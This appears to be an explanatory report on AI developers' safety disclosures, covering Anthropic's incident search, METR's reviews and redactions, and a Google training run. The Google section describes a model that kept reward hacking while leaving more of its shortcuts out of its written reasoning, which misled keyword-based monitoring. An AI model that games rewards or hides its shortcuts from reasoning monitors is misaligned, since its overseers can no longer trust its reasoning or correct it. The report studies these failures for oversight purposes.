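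Preparing material for METR led Anthropic to find a fourth incident in August, before METR had assessed anything. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company's first search had missed the set of transcripts involved. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them (1.9%), which Claude reviewed. The search found the same four incidents again and no others as serious.

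### More access and more redactions

In October 2026, Anthropic began giving a METR team access much like an employee's. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company wants evaluators to see the safety information it can't publish and to report their conclusions.

The team has six researchers with company laptops, office space and internal tools, according to Dmytro Syzov's Ukrainian-language article *Anthropic Lets Independent Researchers Look "Under the Hood"* (2026). Anthropic gave up its veto over what METR publishes but can still demand redactions in narrow categories, such as customer data and model architecture. METR can comment publicly on whether those redactions are justified.

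On 5 November, METR published two assessments of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, both based on far more access than the October review. METR describes a right to redact any non-public information, which is broader than the right described in the announcement.

| | October review of misalignment | November assessment of research speed |
|---|---|---|
| What METR could use | Anthropic's internal risk report | The internal report and extensive other internal data |
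| What Anthropic redacted from METR's text | Nothing | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |
| What readers could check | The reasoning, but not the withheld examples | The main conclusions, and a list of what METR could and could not discuss |

Anthropic said its redactions were meant to remove information that could help other developers go faster. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure what to make of it. The redactions are awkward for readers, who most need the evidence when experts who have seen it could reasonably disagree.

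With deeper access, METR still reached findings that Anthropic had not volunteered. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought the July models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold for automated research. METR had been harsher about the corresponding section in February, concluding in *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim of very low risk. METR (2026) then prepared an updated review because it expected Anthropic to change the public report.

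### A penalty on written reasoning

Google's disclosure concerns a narrower mistake. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and training strengthens whatever behaviour earned a high score. Sometimes the model finds a way to score well without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. For instance, a coding model might write a program that recognises the test questions and returns the expected answers.

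Developers can discourage shortcuts by lowering a model's score when a grader spots one. Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer, and Dragan and Popa (2026) report in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* that in one Google training run, the penalty was accidentally applied to that reasoning too. A model can then avoid the penalty either by giving up shortcuts or by continuing to take them without writing about them.

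The figures are in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage that Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes.

| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Words about hacking in the model's reasoning | Down 61% |
| Features of its solutions that are associated with hacking | Up 26% |
| Share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

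The 61% cannot be a fall in the number of shortcuts that the model openly discussed, because that would conflict with the other figures. If the model took 100 shortcuts at the start, it mentioned about 89 of them. A 61% fall would leave about 35 mentioned shortcuts. Since the model mentioned 63.6% of its shortcuts at the end, it would have taken about 54 in total. That is barely half as many as before, yet the signs of hacking in its solutions rose by 26%.

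If those signs are a fair guide to the number of shortcuts, the 100 became 126. The model then took about 46 of them silently and mentioned about 80:

126 × 36.4% ≈ 46

126 × 63.6% ≈ 80

The number of shortcuts the model mentioned in its reasoning fell by only about 10%, from 89 to 80. Its use of telltale words fell by 61%, which suggests that it also used fewer of them when it did mention a shortcut. An engineer who searched the reasoning for those words would have reported a large improvement, even though the number of shortcuts had grown by a quarter. Even an engineer who read every line would have missed 46 shortcuts, up from 11, because the model didn't mention them.

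Google also compared this with a similar run in which the grader could no longer see the reasoning. In that run, the model discussed hacking about as often at the end as at the start, so the penalty probably caused the silence in the original. But each was a single run, the original was small and no part of it went into a product, and the signs of hacking are only an approximate measure. The effect could be much larger or smaller in a large commercial model.

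### Why the reasoning could not reveal the problem

The refused borrower's table of points came from the arithmetic that produced her score. A model's written reasoning is just more output, although it looks like a similar explanation and is far easier to read. Training can change that reasoning without changing the behaviour it describes. Even before the penalty had any effect, the reasoning left out one in nine shortcuts.

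As in Amsterdam and at Michigan, the pattern appeared only across many cases. Google found it by comparing the reasoning with the solutions at different points in the training run. A customer who has only the finished model can't make that comparison, so she needs the developer to tell her whether anything in training rewarded or punished what the model wrote in its reasoning. Google cited the episode as an example of why it doesn't penalise the content of a model's reasoning.

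Anthropic's risk report bases its claim about covert capabilities partly on the idea that a model with a complicated harmful plan would have to write some of it down, where monitoring could find it. Yet Anthropic says elsewhere that it treats reasoning transcripts cautiously because they may not be faithful. Anthropic also discloses in a later section of the report that its training had exposed models' reasoning to grading pressure, "quite a lot" in Mowshowitz's summary. Readers can connect this with Google's result only because both companies admitted a mistake. The result doesn't prove that the pressure made Claude's reasoning less honest, but it gives readers a good reason to trust the argument from monitoring less.

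### The cost of admitting a fault

Google risked little by admitting its error. The run was small, it was not used in any product, and the lesson supported a policy the company already had. Anthropic made more damaging admissions, including that it had trained directly on misaligned behaviour during a production run and had let agents with access to sensitive resources operate without monitoring or restrictions. It also disclosed that from May 2025 to April 2026, filters meant to stop its models from helping to build biological weapons did not run on conversations with contractors.

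That last admission became The Next Web's headline about 133 million chats. *Anthropic Raises AI Misalignment and Cybersecurity Risk in Latest Model Report* (2026), an entry in the OECD's monitor of AI incidents and hazards, also covers the risk report. The entry is AI-generated and doesn't represent the OECD's official view, but it puts Anthropic on a public list of hazards because of what the company wrote about itself. A developer with the same faults but a vaguer report would have avoided both the headline and the entry.

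Some of this is deserved. Eleven months without the filters is a serious lapse, and the company's disclosure should not excuse it. But developers may learn to look less carefully for faults, which is also a danger with California's reports on internal use. METR acknowledges the same risk in a note on what companies should share, according to a machine-written summary by PulseAugur. Not looking for faults is worse than concealing them, because it leaves no record for an auditor or a court to find.

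Anthropic's candour also earned it some credit with Mowshowitz, who had been sceptical of the risk reports but changed his mind. He had expected mistakes at least as bad and had not expected Anthropic to reveal them all, so the report left him moderately more positive about the company. His view was conditional on Anthropic not silently omitting the worst mistakes, and public readers cannot check whether it did.

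### Confidential review alongside publication

The best argument for confidential review is that a reviewer with the internal version of a risk report can check at least part of it. A developer also gains less by omitting a fault that outsiders are likely to find anyway, and has more reason to disclose it first. Without that pressure, companies will probably keep disclosing small, instructive errors like Google's, while disclosure of embarrassing ones will depend on the goodwill of whoever is in charge. In its note, METR suggests several channels for sensitive facts, including government bodies, outside researchers and trusted intermediaries, so a company can share them without making them public.

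Confidential review can't replace publication, however. Ajeya Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can. Other developers could then copy methods that work, and scientists outside the industry, who gain much less from rapid progress, could join the debate about standards. Readers could also tell a thorough investigation from a friendly one, which they can't do if the evaluator publishes only a verdict.

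Cotra also doubts that the field is ready for audits in the usual sense. An accountant can verify a balance sheet because there are agreed rules for drawing one up, but there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. She finds companies' safety claims too general to prove or disprove, and wants outsiders to conduct investigations that produce new evidence. She accepts that some redaction is unavoidable.

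METR's October review supports her view that evidence is needed, because the published examples alone made the monitoring look better than it was. But Anthropic probably would not have published examples that reveal a gap in its defences, and it had a legitimate reason not to. In such cases, a reviewer can at least be required to state what kind of evidence is missing, whether it makes the company look better or worse, and whether the conclusion depends on it. For its November assessments, METR had the right to disclose whether its conclusions depended on missing evidence. The company could also publish the examples after it has closed the gap, as with California's incident reports.
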